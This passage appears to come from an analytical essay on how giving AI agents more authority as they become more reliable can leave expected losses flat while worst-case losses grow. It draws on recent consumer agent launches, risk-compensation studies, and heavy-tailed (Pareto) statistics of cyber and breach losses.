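Both studies' data end before two large companies began offering agents to consumers. Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. Muse can send emails, book travel and sell a car without step-by-step direction, according to Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026), which also reported concerns inside Meta that the technology mismanages its access to sensitive personal data. Meta says Muse can also open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

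Meta's safeguards for its Muse agent include a dedicated virtual machine, an isolated computing environment that holds both the agent and the user's data. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Muse carries out a plan once the user authorizes it, and that a separate agent called Sentinel helps prevent actions the user hasn't approved. Isolation protects the data from outsiders, but it wouldn't stop Muse from selling a user's car for too little.

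OpenAI followed on September 29 with agents called Dots. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists their tasks as scheduling meetings, arranging travel, making budgets, debugging computer systems and writing code. Each agent has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement.

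OpenAI has been more gradual with money. Earlier in 2026 it let users connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT. ChatGPT could see balances and transactions but could not control the accounts, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI tests financial data integration in ChatGPT*. In November OpenAI added a wallet for payments, which hides the card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that the user reviews the items and the total, then approves them with a fingerprint or face scan.

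If the user must approve every purchase, an agent that misreads an order can't make a hundred wrong payments overnight unless the user approves all of them. This check doesn't prevent mistakes that involve no payment, such as emailing the wrong client. It may also be temporary, since OpenAI expects users to eventually let agents make purchases without approval, within limits on spending, category or time period. The most a mistake could cost would then depend on the limits the user had chosen, perhaps months earlier.

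An agent's authority also depends on the companies it deals with, not only on its owner. Constantin reports that United Airlines, Amazon, Schwab and JPMorgan block agents or have announced that they will. An owner who is willing to let an agent trade shares may find that the broker doesn't allow it.

### Why a more reliable agent may get riskier work

Some of the growth in authority has little to do with reliability. Tools have become easier to make, partly because AI helps to write them. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. People also get tired of clicking "approve". But agents also gain authority because they become more reliable, and this is the main reason that fewer mistakes need not mean less harm. Anthropic compares this to an expert mountain guide, who may lead clients into more danger than a novice would because the expert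 takes them on harder climbs.

A simple model makes the reasoning exact. Let *b* be the benefit, in dollars per action, of giving an agent some permission. Let *r* be its misbehavior rate and *s* the severity of a misbehavior under that permission. An owner who cares only about the average outcome grants the permission if

*b* > *r* × *s*, or equivalently *s* < *b*/*r*

The largest severity the owner will tolerate is therefore *b*/*r*. Suppose a permission saves $1 per action. If the agent misbehaves once in 1,000 actions, the owner accepts mistakes that cost up to $1,000. If a new model misbehaves once in 10,000 actions, the limit rises to $10,000. The riskiest permission the owner will grant has an expected loss of about $1 per action in both cases, even though the new model misbehaves a tenth as often.

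This holds only at the margin. Permissions that the agent already had become ten times safer, and the total risk depends on how many riskier ones could still be granted. In the next example, an owner can choose among four permissions. The agent would use each one 1,000 times a year, and each use is worth $1. A misbehavior costs $50 under the first permission, $500 under the second, $5,000 under the third and $50,000 under the fourth.

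| Misbehavior rate | Permissions granted | Expected misbehaviors a year | Expected loss a year | Largest single loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $50, $500 | 2 | $550 | $500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50, $500, $5,000 | 0.3 | $555 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | all four | 0.04 | $555.50 | $50,000 |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, misbehaviors fall by 98%, the expected loss hardly changes, and the largest loss grows a hundredfold. The owner isn't being reckless, because the benefit doubles from $2,000 to $4,000 a year with almost no increase in expected loss.

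The flat total comes from having one new permission at each tenfold step in severity. If no $5,000 permission existed, the first improvement would cut the expected loss from $550 to $55. If there were five of them, the loss would rise to $2,555. More generally, suppose that all permissions are worth the same per action, the agent uses them equally often, and the number available at severity *s* is proportional to *s*^−γ, where γ is below 2. Adding up *r* × *s* over every permission with a severity below *b*/*r* gives

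total expected loss ∝ *r*^(γ−1)

When γ is 1, as in the table, the total doesn't depend on the misbehavior rate. When γ is 1.5, high-stakes permissions are scarcer, and a tenfold fall in the rate cuts the total by about two-thirds. When γ is 0.5, they are more common, and the same fall roughly triples the total. Nobody has measured γ for agents. Stein found fewer tools for high-stakes occupations than for medium-stakes ones, which might suggest a high value, but the O\*NET scores don't convert into dollars.

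The assumption that every permission is worth the same is also doubtful, because controlling a large account is usually worth more than controlling a small one. If the benefit grows in proportion to the severity, the model has a threshold: an owner who gains $1 for every $1,000 at risk would refuse every permission while the agent misbehaves more than once in 1,000 actions, and grant them all as soon as it does better. A small improvement in reliability could then greatly increase the agent's authority.

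### Do owners behave this way?

Anthropic's data partly fit the model. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections even if nobody trusts it more, so the drop doesn't show that staff gave it more authority.

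The longest turns lengthened smoothly across releases, rather than jumping whenever a better model came out, as we would expect if owners responded mainly to reliability. Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements also played a part. Habit could increase an agent's authority just as reliability does, but without making the agent any safer.

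Owners may also be more cautious than in the model. A company that could not survive a $50,000 loss won't accept a small chance of one just because the gains outweigh the losses on average. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those who deploy agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", in which agents could handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is a comparison of the 42-minute turns at the 99.9th percentile with an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because METR's figure is the time a human would need, and the model succeeded only half the time. Still, if owners are holding back, better models are probably reducing expected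 losses for now, and authority could grow later without further improvement in the models.

Owners may also depart from the model by misjudging severity, which makes things worse. Suppose an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 actions. An owner who thinks a mistake would cost $1,000 when it would really cost $10,000 will accept an expected loss of $10 per action for a benefit of $1. Reliability makes this error harder to correct. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a year, its owner has ten chances a year, on average, to find out what mistakes cost. If it misbehaves only once in 100,000 actions, the owner waits ten years on average for the first mistake.

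Much of the harm may also fall on people other than the agent's owner. If an owner bears only a quarter of the harm from a mistake, they will tolerate a severity of up to 4*b*/*r*, where the total expected loss is four times the benefit. A personal agent that leaks an inbox exposes everyone who wrote to its user, and those people had no say in its permissions.

### Evidence from drivers and floods

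Researchers in other fields have long studied whether people respond to safety improvements by taking more risk, a response called risk compensation. Peltzman (1975) argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that American safety rules for new cars had not reduced total road deaths. Fewer occupants died in each accident, but he estimated that drivers took more risks and that the additional accidents and pedestrian deaths cancelled out the gain.

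Later research mostly contradicts the idea that more careless driving cancels out the safety benefit of seat belts. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared US states as their belt laws and belt use changed. They found that belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that people who wore belts drove more carelessly.

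Drivers compensated more for antilock brakes, by taking more risks. *Improved Safety Through Technical Measures?* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) describes a Munich fleet in which taxis with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, and the drivers with antilock brakes took corners more sharply. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) likewise found no significant effect of airbags and antilock brakes on collisions or injuries among drivers in Washington State, and suggested that drivers had used the added safety to travel faster.

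*Risky Business* (Hedlund, 2000), a review of such studies, offers an explanation for the difference. People are more likely to compensate for a safety measure when they notice it, when it affects them, when they can gain from changing their behavior, and when they are free to change it. Drivers notice better brakes at every corner but forget they are wearing a seat belt. Agent owners seem more like the drivers with better brakes, because they see the agent succeed every day, save time by supervising it less, and can change its permissions in a few clicks.

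Driving is an imperfect comparison because a confident driver can go only somewhat faster, while an owner can raise an agent's spending limit a hundredfold. Flood protection is closer to the *b*/*r* model. White (1945) argued in *Human Adjustment to Floods* that levees and dams encourage people to build on flood plains. The levees stop small floods, but the rare flood that overtops them destroys a town where there used to be fields. It is hard to tell how much of the building the levees cause, because towns also put levees where they already expect to grow.

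The studies of drivers suggest that extra risk-taking doesn't generally cancel out a safety improvement completely, but even a partial offset would matter. If a model misbehaves a tenth as often and its owner responds by giving it permissions that triple the damage a mistake can do, the expected loss falls by 70%, but the worst single mistake does three times as much damage as before.

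## Why can incident counts mislead when losses are heavy-tailed?

A year's losses from a company's agents are the sum of a random number of random amounts. If *N* incidents happen and they cost *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on, the total is

*S* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₙ, with *n* = *N*

Actuaries call *S* a compound loss. Suppose that all the costs follow the same distribution and don't depend on how many incidents there are. A year with exactly *n* incidents then has an expected total of *n* × E[*X*], where E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. Averaging over *n* gives

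E[*S*] = E[*N*] × E[*X*]

If someone notices every misbehavior, E[*N*] is the misbehavior rate times exposure and E[*X*] is the mean severity, so their product is the same expected loss as before. A count of incidents estimates only E[*N*].

If incidents happen independently at a steady average rate, the variance of the yearly total *S* is E[*N*] × E[*X*²]. Because the losses are squared, rare million-dollar mistakes make a year's total much less predictable than many $10 mistakes with the same expected total. Both formulas need E[*X*] and E[*X*²] to be finite, and for very heavy-tailed losses they may not be.

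### The Pareto distribution

The standard model of a heavy-tailed loss is the Pareto distribution, in which the exceedance probability (the chance that a loss is larger than *x*) is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α, for *x* ≥ *m*

Here *m* is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index. When α is 1.5, losses over $10,000 are about 32 times rarer than losses over $1,000, because 10^1.5 is about 32. When α is 1, they are only ten times rarer.

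The mean of a positive quantity is the area under its exceedance curve. The curve stays at 1 until *x* reaches *m* and then falls, so

E[*X*] = *m* + ∫ (*m*/*x*)^α d*x* (from *m* to infinity) = α*m*/(α − 1)

if α is above 1. At α = 1 or below, the area is infinite. A similar calculation gives E[*X*²] = α*m*²/(α − 2) when α is above 2. At α = 2 or below, E[*X*²] is infinite and so is the variance.

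Grouping losses by size shows when their mean is finite. Losses between $10,000 and $100,000 are ten times larger than those between $1,000 and $10,000, and 10^α times rarer, so they contribute 10^(1−α) times as much to the mean. At α = 1.5, each tenfold step up in size contributes about a third as much as the step before, so the sum converges. At α = 1, every step contributes equally, so the sum grows without limit. The variance depends on squared losses, which grow a hundredfold at each step, so it is finite only when α is above 2.

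Any real list of losses has a finite average, even when the underlying distribution has an infinite mean. Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that this average is a poor guide to the next list, because it can change enormously from one list to another. As more losses come in, the average tends to infinity instead of settling, as Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, so collecting more data doesn't help in the usual way.

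Losses can be very concentrated even when the mean is finite. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, give the share of the total that comes from the worst fraction *q* of cases as *q*^((α−1)/α). For the worst 1% this works out as follows:

| Tail index α | Mean loss | Variance | Share of losses from the worst 1% of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
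| 3 | 1.5*m* | finite | 5% |
| 2 | 2*m* | infinite | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3*m* | infinite | 22% |
| 1.2 | 6*m* | infinite | 46% |
| 1.1 | 11*m* | infinite | 66% |

At α = 1.1, preventing the mildest 99% of incidents would remove only about a third of the expected loss.

### Ten times fewer incidents

A falling incident count can still be informative when losses are heavy-tailed. The expected number of losses above *x* is E[*N*] × (*m*/*x*)^α, where *N* is the number of incidents, *m* is the smallest loss, and α sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. If α and *m* stay the same, a tenfold fall in expected incidents means a tenfold fall in expected disasters. The count misleads when α or *m* changes at the same time. Either might change when owners give more authority to agents that have become more reliable.

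Take an invented industry whose agents cause 100,000 incidents a year, with a minimum loss of $100 and an α of 1.5. Better models then cut the incidents to 10,000, but the agents also get access to more valuable systems and α drops to 1.2. The mean loss rises from $300 to $600, so the expected total falls fivefold, from $30 million a year to $6 million. The expected numbers of incidents above each size change like this:

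| Loss larger than | Before (α = 1.5) | After (α = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| $1,000 | 3,162 | 631 |
| $10,000 | 100 | 40 |
| $100,000 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| $1 million | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| $10 million | 0.003 | 0.010 |

Losses above $1 million, or 10,000 times the minimum, become about 1.6 times as frequent, going from about once in ten years to about once in six. Losses above $10 million become about three times as frequent. Losses above about $215,000 are as frequent as before, and losses above any lower threshold become less frequent.

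A large firm that can absorb any single loss is better off than before, but a small firm that would be bankrupted by a $1 million loss is more likely to be ruined, even though it has a tenth as many incidents.

The same reversal can happen with no change in α. If every loss becomes *k* times larger, losses above any fixed large size become *k*^α times as frequent. At α = 1.5, making every loss five times larger produces about 11 times as many million-dollar losses. If the number of incidents also falls tenfold, million-dollar losses still become slightly more frequent, even though the expected total loss halves.

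The greater risk would take a long time to notice. Even in the riskier version of the industry, there is a 45% chance that five years pass without a million-dollar loss, whereas the tenfold drop in incidents would be visible within weeks.

The drop in α from 1.5 to 1.2 is an assumption, and the actual effect of giving agents more authority is unknown. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers of agents face a similar danger, because losses could become heavy-tailed if companies make little effort to control the worst risks.

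### Why record losses keep rising

News reports tend to feature the largest loss so far, and that figure rises even if nothing about severity has changed. The largest of *n* losses is below *x* only if all *n* are, which has probability

(1 − (*m*/*x*)^α)^*n*

A rough guide to the size of the largest loss is the size that one loss in *n* exceeds. Setting (*m*/*x*)^α equal to 1/*n* gives

*x* = *m* × *n*^(1/α)

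With a minimum loss of $100 and an α of 1.5, the worst incident typically costs about $10,000 among 1,000 incidents, $215,000 among 100,000 and $1 million among a million. Ten times as many incidents make the typical largest loss 3.2 times larger at α = 2, 4.6 times at α = 1.5 and ten times at α = 1. Newman derives the same growth rate for the average largest loss, when that average is finite.

The growing number of incidents weakens one piece of evidence that AI mistakes are becoming more severe. Trout and colleagues point to rising maximum losses, but the incident index they cite roughly quadrupled from 2023 to 2025. At α = 1.5, four times as many incidents would make a year's worst loss about 2.5 times larger even if severity did not change.

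Even without heavy tails, a year with more incidents is more likely to contain the worst loss. If incidents occur in the ratio 1:2:4 over three years and their severities all follow the same distribution, the third year has a four-in-seven chance of containing the worst loss, because it contains four-sevenths of the incidents. The largest loss on record is evidence of rising severity only if it grows faster than the increase in incidents would explain.

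The growth depends on the number of incidents rather than usage itself. If the misbehavior rate fell as fast as usage grew, the number of incidents would be the same each year, and the worst loss in a year would not tend to rise. The largest loss to date would still rise slowly, because incidents would keep accumulating.

The worst loss so far is a poor guide to how large the next record loss will be. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives the example of a planner who builds a levee to the height of the worst past flood. That flood must itself have exceeded the previous record, so a planner who had used the same method earlier would have built too low. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, those above a level *u* average α*u*/(α − 1). If a company's reserve equals its worst loss so far, the first loss to exceed it will therefore average about three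 times the reserve when α is 1.5, and six times when α is 1.2.

### Averages that are usually too low

When losses are heavy-tailed, the average of a company's recorded losses is usually lower than the true mean.

With α = 1.2 and a minimum loss of $100, as before, the true mean is $600. Only one incident in 1,000 costs more than about $31,600, but those incidents contribute 32% of the mean. A company with 1,000 incidents has a 37% chance of having none that large, and its average loss per incident will then be around $410. It has another 37% chance of having exactly one. There is an even chance that this incident costs less than $56,000, which would put the average below about $470. Across many such companies, the overall average comes close to $600 only because a few of them have enormous losses.

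Individual losses are even more lopsided. At α = 1.2, about 88% of incidents cause losses below the mean. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives a figure of 92% for the Pareto distribution behind the "80/20" rule, in which a fifth of the cases account for four-fifths of the total. A manager who looks at a handful of incidents will nearly always see small ones.

*How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) estimates how many observations would make the average as stable as an average of 30 observations from a normal distribution (the bell curve). Even for a Pareto distribution with α = 3, which has finite variance, its approximation gives 543. For the 80/20 case it gives more than a billion, which is more incidents than any company will ever have.

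Estimates of concentration have the same bias. Taleb and Douady simulated Pareto losses with α = 1.1, where the largest 1% of losses account for 66% of the total. In samples of 1,000, the largest 1% accounted for only 41% on average, and even in samples of 100 million they accounted for 61%. Splitting the data increases the bias. If ten companies each estimate concentration from their own incident logs, the average of their estimates, weighted by each company's losses, will tend to be lower than the estimate from one combined log. Companies that don't share incident data will therefore tend to think their industry's losses are more evenly spread than they are.

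A quiet period is therefore weak evidence that risk has fallen. Taleb argues in his book that a few years with fewer war deaths don't show that violence has declined, because most of the deaths come from rare wars, while a single huge war could show that violence is worse than people thought. The same caution applies to a year of low AI losses. But a large drop in the number of small incidents is solid evidence that their underlying rate has fallen, because small incidents are numerous.

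### One loss can outweigh the rest

When the total of heavy-tailed losses is very large, the cause is usually one huge loss rather than several moderately large ones. For two independent losses with α = 1.5 and a minimum of $100, the chance that at least one exceeds $1 million is about two in a million. The chance that both exceed $500,000, which would also bring the total above $1 million, is 250,000 times smaller. For losses that follow an exponential distribution, which has a much thinner tail, a single loss above a given size is only about twice as likely as two losses above half that size.

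When the tail exponent α is below 1, one loss can make up a large part of the total, however many incidents there are. At α = 0.7, the sum of many losses is on average only about 3.3 times the largest loss. Removing the largest incident from the log could then reduce the year's total by a third or more, while reducing the count by only one.

Insurance normally works by pooling many losses so that they average out, but this fails when the mean is infinite. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that for independent Pareto losses with α of 1 or below, a weighted average of several losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given size. They call the result unexpected because it holds at every size, so anyone who prefers smaller losses should prefer not to pool.

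Imagine 100 firms that agree to split all their losses equally. Each firm pays a hundredth of any loss but shares in a hundred times as many. The chance that a firm has to pay more than a given, very large sum changes by a factor of 100^(1−α), where α is the tail exponent. At α = 1.5 the chance falls tenfold, so pooling works well, but at α = 0.7 it rises about fourfold. Trout and colleagues apply this to an insurer of AI agents. If one claim can exceed all the others together, each new policy increases the risk of a catastrophic loss faster than it adds premiums to cover one.

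The theorem assumes that neither losses nor the amounts firms share have an upper limit. In practice, an insurance policy pays only up to a maximum. If no loss can exceed $1 million, a hundredth share of one loss can't exceed $10,000. With such a limit, pooling can still raise a firm's chance of paying a moderately large sum, but it protects the firm from the very largest ones.

### How a loss cap changes the mean

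Suppose that no misbehavior can cost more than a cap *c*, because the agent's account runs out or an operator stops it. A loss that would have been larger than *c* then costs exactly *c*. The mean is the area under the exceedance curve up to *c* and no further, which for α other than 1 is

mean = *m* + *m* × ((*c*/*m*)^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)

For α = 1 it is *m* × (1 + ln(*c*/*m*)). With a minimum loss of 1, the formulas give:

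| Tail index α | Mean with a cap of 1,000 | Mean with a cap of 1,000,000 | Mean with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 7.9 | 14.8 | infinite |
| 0.7 | 24 | 208 | infinite |

At α = 1.5, raising the cap a thousandfold hardly changes the mean loss, because the largest losses are too rare to add much. At α = 0.7, the same change makes the mean almost nine times larger. In that case, an owner who raised the cap this much while installing a model that misbehaves 80% less often would still increase the expected loss to about 1.7 times its previous level.

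In the table, the account is empty once losses reach the limit, so any larger loss is cut to the limit. If a rule instead rejects any payment above the limit, those losses become zero. At α = 0.7, the means are then about 16 and 145, which are lower than in the table but grow by nearly the same factor.

The calculation assumes that α stays the same when the cap rises. This would be wrong if, for instance, an agent got a larger account but kept making purchases of the same size. A higher cap raises the expected loss only if some mistakes can cause losses above the old cap.

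### What can a clean record prove?

Suppose an agent has taken *n* actions without ever causing a severe loss. If each action independently has a probability *p* of causing one, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly rule out values of *p* that would make the record less than 5% likely. This leaves

*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 20 is very nearly 3. People call this the rule of three. After 10,000 actions without a severe loss, one can say with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 3 in 10,000 per action. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying the reliability of AI systems trained by trial and error, uses the same formula at 90% confidence, where about 45 trials without a failure are enough to put the failure rate below 5%.

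The rule only limits the probability of a severe loss, and the expected loss may still be large. If a severe loss costs $1 million, a probability of 3 in 10,000 comes to $300 per action. An owner who gains $1 per action from a permission would need about three million clean actions before the record alone showed that the expected loss from million-dollar mistakes was no greater than the gain. For ten-million-dollar losses, the owner would need 30 million. In 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could cite 200 reactor-years without a melted core. By the same rule, that record excluded only frequencies above about one in 67 reactor-years. The commission had to rely on engineering analysis to support any lower estimate, and owners of agents are mostly in the same position.

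Even this modest conclusion assumes that the observed actions resemble those the agent will take in the future, that somebody notices every severe loss, and that the trials are independent. An agent's clean record with read-only access includes no trials of what it does with permission to delete, and a thousand copies of one model reading the same input are not independent trials.

Tests before release face the same limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that when the true rate of harm is below a certain level, no test up to a given size can produce a clean result that is informative evidence of safety, however varied its prompts. If a system does harm once in 100,000 tries, a test of 1,000 tries will find nothing 99% of the time. For a system ten times safer, the same test would find nothing 99.9% of the time, so a clean result barely helps to tell the two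 apart.

Testers can do somewhat better by tracking the kinds of failure they find. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method that estimates, during testing, an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a previously unseen failure. Testing stops when the limit is low enough. The limit has to come from the test results because no useful limit fixed in advance could hold for every system. If a system has enough different rare failures, almost any input could reveal a new one. The method controls the probability of an unseen failure but not the damage it could do, so a developer who stops testing at a chance of one in 10,000 still has to assess that damage.

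### Objection: real losses are bounded

No loss can exceed all the money in the world, so no real loss distribution has an infinite mean. Chen and Wang accept this but defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the available data better, and because adding a bound can make the results depend heavily on the analyst's choice of bound. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) lists nuclear accidents, cyber losses and banks' operational losses among the risks that researchers have modeled with infinite means.

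Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, study losses that have an upper limit far above anything in the record. Data on such losses look the same as data from a distribution with no limit. Taleb and Cirillo propose estimating the shape of the tail from the data, accounting for the known limit separately, and computing a "shadow mean" that includes losses that are possible but haven't happened yet.

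In the α = 0.7 example, incident data alone can't reliably determine the expected loss. The mean is about 208 times the minimum loss if losses are capped at 1 million times the minimum, and about 417 times if the cap is 10 million. But a list of 1,000 incidents has only a 6% chance of including a loss that reaches even the lower cap. In the other 94% of cases, the list can't be used to distinguish the two caps, although the higher cap implies twice the expected loss.

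The objection is much stronger for agents than for earthquakes, because an agent's owner often sets and knows the limit on losses. If an agent can't lose more than $5,000 per misbehavior, 1,000 incidents can't cost more than $5 million, whatever α is, and an ordinary average of past losses works reasonably well. Heavy-tailed reasoning applies to agents whose limits are high or unknown, such as one that can deploy code to a payment system. It also applies when many limited losses can happen together. Taleb and Cirillo make this point about reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), whose contracts nearly always have a maximum payout but may all depend on the same source of risk.

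### Objection: another distribution may fit as well

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, also produces many small losses and a few huge ones, but its mean and variance are always finite. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tested 24 data sets thought to follow a power law, the family that includes the Pareto distribution. They ruled out a power law for seven and found it plausible for the other 17, but they found it convincing compared with the alternatives in only one case, the frequency of words in a novel. They found it "extremely difficult" to tell a lognormal from a power law without a very large amount of data.

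The choice of distribution greatly affects the estimated chance of extreme losses. For example, a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a lognormal can give the same chances of a loss exceeding 10 times and 100 times the minimum. Under either, about 32 of 1,000 incidents would exceed the lower level and one the higher, so the company could hardly tell from its records which distribution fits better. But the chance that a loss exceeds 10,000 times the minimum is one in a million under the Pareto distribution and about one in 72 million under the lognormal. Clauset and colleagues warn that distributions that look the same within the data can lead to enormously different conclusions about large, rare events.

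This is a fair objection to any confident forecast of catastrophe that extends a Pareto curve far beyond the recorded losses, but it is a weaker defense of incident counts. In this lognormal, the worst 1% of incidents account for about 32% of total losses, compared with 22% for the Pareto distribution. The lognormal has thinner extremes but also more very small losses, so the incident count would be at least as poor a guide to the total. Taleb makes the related point that a lognormal with a wide spread behaves much like a power law in samples of realistic size.

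*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) provides a little direct evidence on how severe AI errors are. It graded the severity of errors made by 21 language models. A stretched exponential, whose tail is thinner than any power law's, fitted the grades best for 13 models, a power law with a cutoff for four, and an ordinary exponential for the other four. Neither a pure power law nor a lognormal was the best fit for any model. But the severity scale has only eight levels above zero, so it can't show the shape of the far tail, and it grades errors in text, not the losses that agents cause by acting on them.

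### Objection: nobody can measure the tail index well enough

The usual estimate of α, called the Hill estimator, uses only the losses above some threshold *u*. If there are *k* of them, the estimate is

α ≈ *k* / Σ ln(*xᵢ*/*u*)

Losses that are larger relative to the threshold increase the sum and lower the estimate of α. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* recommends estimating α first and then computing the mean from it, because α, unlike the plain average, reflects losses that haven't occurred yet.

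This works better than averaging, but the estimate can still be imprecise. Its standard error is about α/√*k*, where *k* is the number of large losses. With 100 large losses and an estimated α of 1.2, the 95% range runs from about 0.96 to 1.44. The mean loss would be about 3.3 times the minimum at the top of that range and infinite at the bottom. Narrowing the range to between 1.1 and 1.3 would take nearly 600 large losses, and the mean could still be anywhere from 4.3 to 11 times the minimum.

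The threshold is also hard to choose. If it is too low, the estimate includes small losses that don't follow a power law, and if it is too high, few losses are left to estimate from. In simulations, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 observations above the threshold to locate it well, though they consider about 50 enough for a usable estimate of α once the threshold is known. With 100 observations or fewer, their test couldn't distinguish power-law data from lognormal or even exponential data.

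Incident records, unlike simulated data, depend on which losses get reported. Large losses are more likely to reach a court or a newspaper, so a public database probably misses many more small losses than large ones. This biases the estimate of α downward, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. If companies settle their worst cases in secret, that would push the estimate upward.

More careful statistics can't fully overcome the lack of data. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) shows that for Pareto models with a finite mean, *N* observations don't generally allow a reliable estimate of the average loss in the worst cases once the probability of those cases is below roughly a constant divided by *N*. Regulators call this average the expected shortfall. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) notes that it doesn't exist if the mean is infinite. For heavy-tailed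 losses, the 2010 paper also notes that estimates of the loss that will be exceeded with a given probability usually have much smaller errors than estimates of the expected shortfall.

Because α is hard to measure, a few dozen incidents usually can't show that an agent's losses have an infinite mean. They also can't show that the tail has stayed the same, which people assume when they conclude from a falling incident count that the expected loss has fallen too.

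## How heavy are the tails of comparable losses?

AI agents have too short a record for anyone to estimate their largest losses directly. The closest comparisons are losses from data breaches, cyberattacks, software failures and costly mistakes at banks. Studies that fit a power law to such losses mostly put the tail index α between 0.6 and 1.2. Many of the estimates are below 1, where the mean is infinite unless something caps the losses. Raising the cap on an agent's losses increases its mean loss far more at an α of 0.7 than at 1.2.

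### Stolen records

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data, mostly in the United States, from 2000 to November 2008, and measured each by the number of identities exposed. Above about 70,000 identities, the sizes followed a power law with α = 0.7 ± 0.1. The rate of breaches rose sharply until July 2006 and then leveled off, but the distribution of their sizes stayed the same throughout. It was also about the same for companies, schools and universities, government agencies and medical institutions.

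In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) studied 2,253 US breaches between 2005 and September 2015 and reached a different conclusion. They tried more than 20 distributions and rejected all but the lognormal, whose mean is always finite. They also found that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent over the decade. They attributed the apparent growth to a few enormous breaches, which any heavy-tailed distribution occasionally produces.

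These results conflict less than they seem to. Maillart and Sornette fitted a curve only to the largest breaches, while Edwards and colleagues fitted a lognormal curve to all breaches, using a test that is mainly sensitive to the middle of a distribution. The largest breaches in their data do depart from that curve. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) examined the tail of hacking breaches since 2014 and couldn't distinguish a lognormal from a Pareto distribution with an upper limit. Unlike the Edwards study, it found that hacking breaches were getting larger, though other kinds were not.

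Both earlier data sets leave out breaches that never became public. They also measure breaches by the number of records, and converting records to money is very uncertain. When Edwards and colleagues projected the cost of breaches over three years, one cost model gave $4 billion and another gave $179 billion.

If the cost of a breach grows as the number of records raised to a power *c*, the tail index in dollars is α/*c*, where α is the tail index for records. With an α of 0.7 and costs proportional to records, the index in dollars is also 0.7 and the mean cost is infinite. But if doubling the records raises the cost by only 41%, *c* is 0.5, the index is 1.4 and the mean cost is finite. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that larger breaches cost less per record.

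### Cyber losses in money

Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, avoided this conversion by using recorded costs of cyber incidents from a database of operational losses. They fitted the tail separately, above a threshold that divides "cyber risks of daily life" from extreme ones. According to Chen and Wang, this study and a later one by Eling and Schnell (2020) found tail indices between 0.6 and 0.7, so a tail measured in money can be as heavy as one measured in records. The main weakness is the database. According to *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses of German organisations*, studies of this kind, including the one by Edwards and colleagues, rely on public data whose quality and completeness nobody can ensure.

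Public and private records can give very different estimates of the typical loss. Cyentia's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study*, which uses public records of incidents and losses from 2008 through 2024, puts the median loss at almost $3 million. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study*, which uses insurance claims, puts the median for 2024 at about $110,000. The gap may exist partly because many of the insurers' customers are small businesses, but expensive incidents are also more likely to become public.

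The newest large dataset covers 69,683 US insurance claims for incidents from January 2019 to October 2025. Insurers recorded losses on 38,181 of them. Half of these losses were above $83,000, a tenth were above $920,000, and the top 2.5% were above $5 million. The average is more than $1 million, though Verizon doesn't publish the exact figure.

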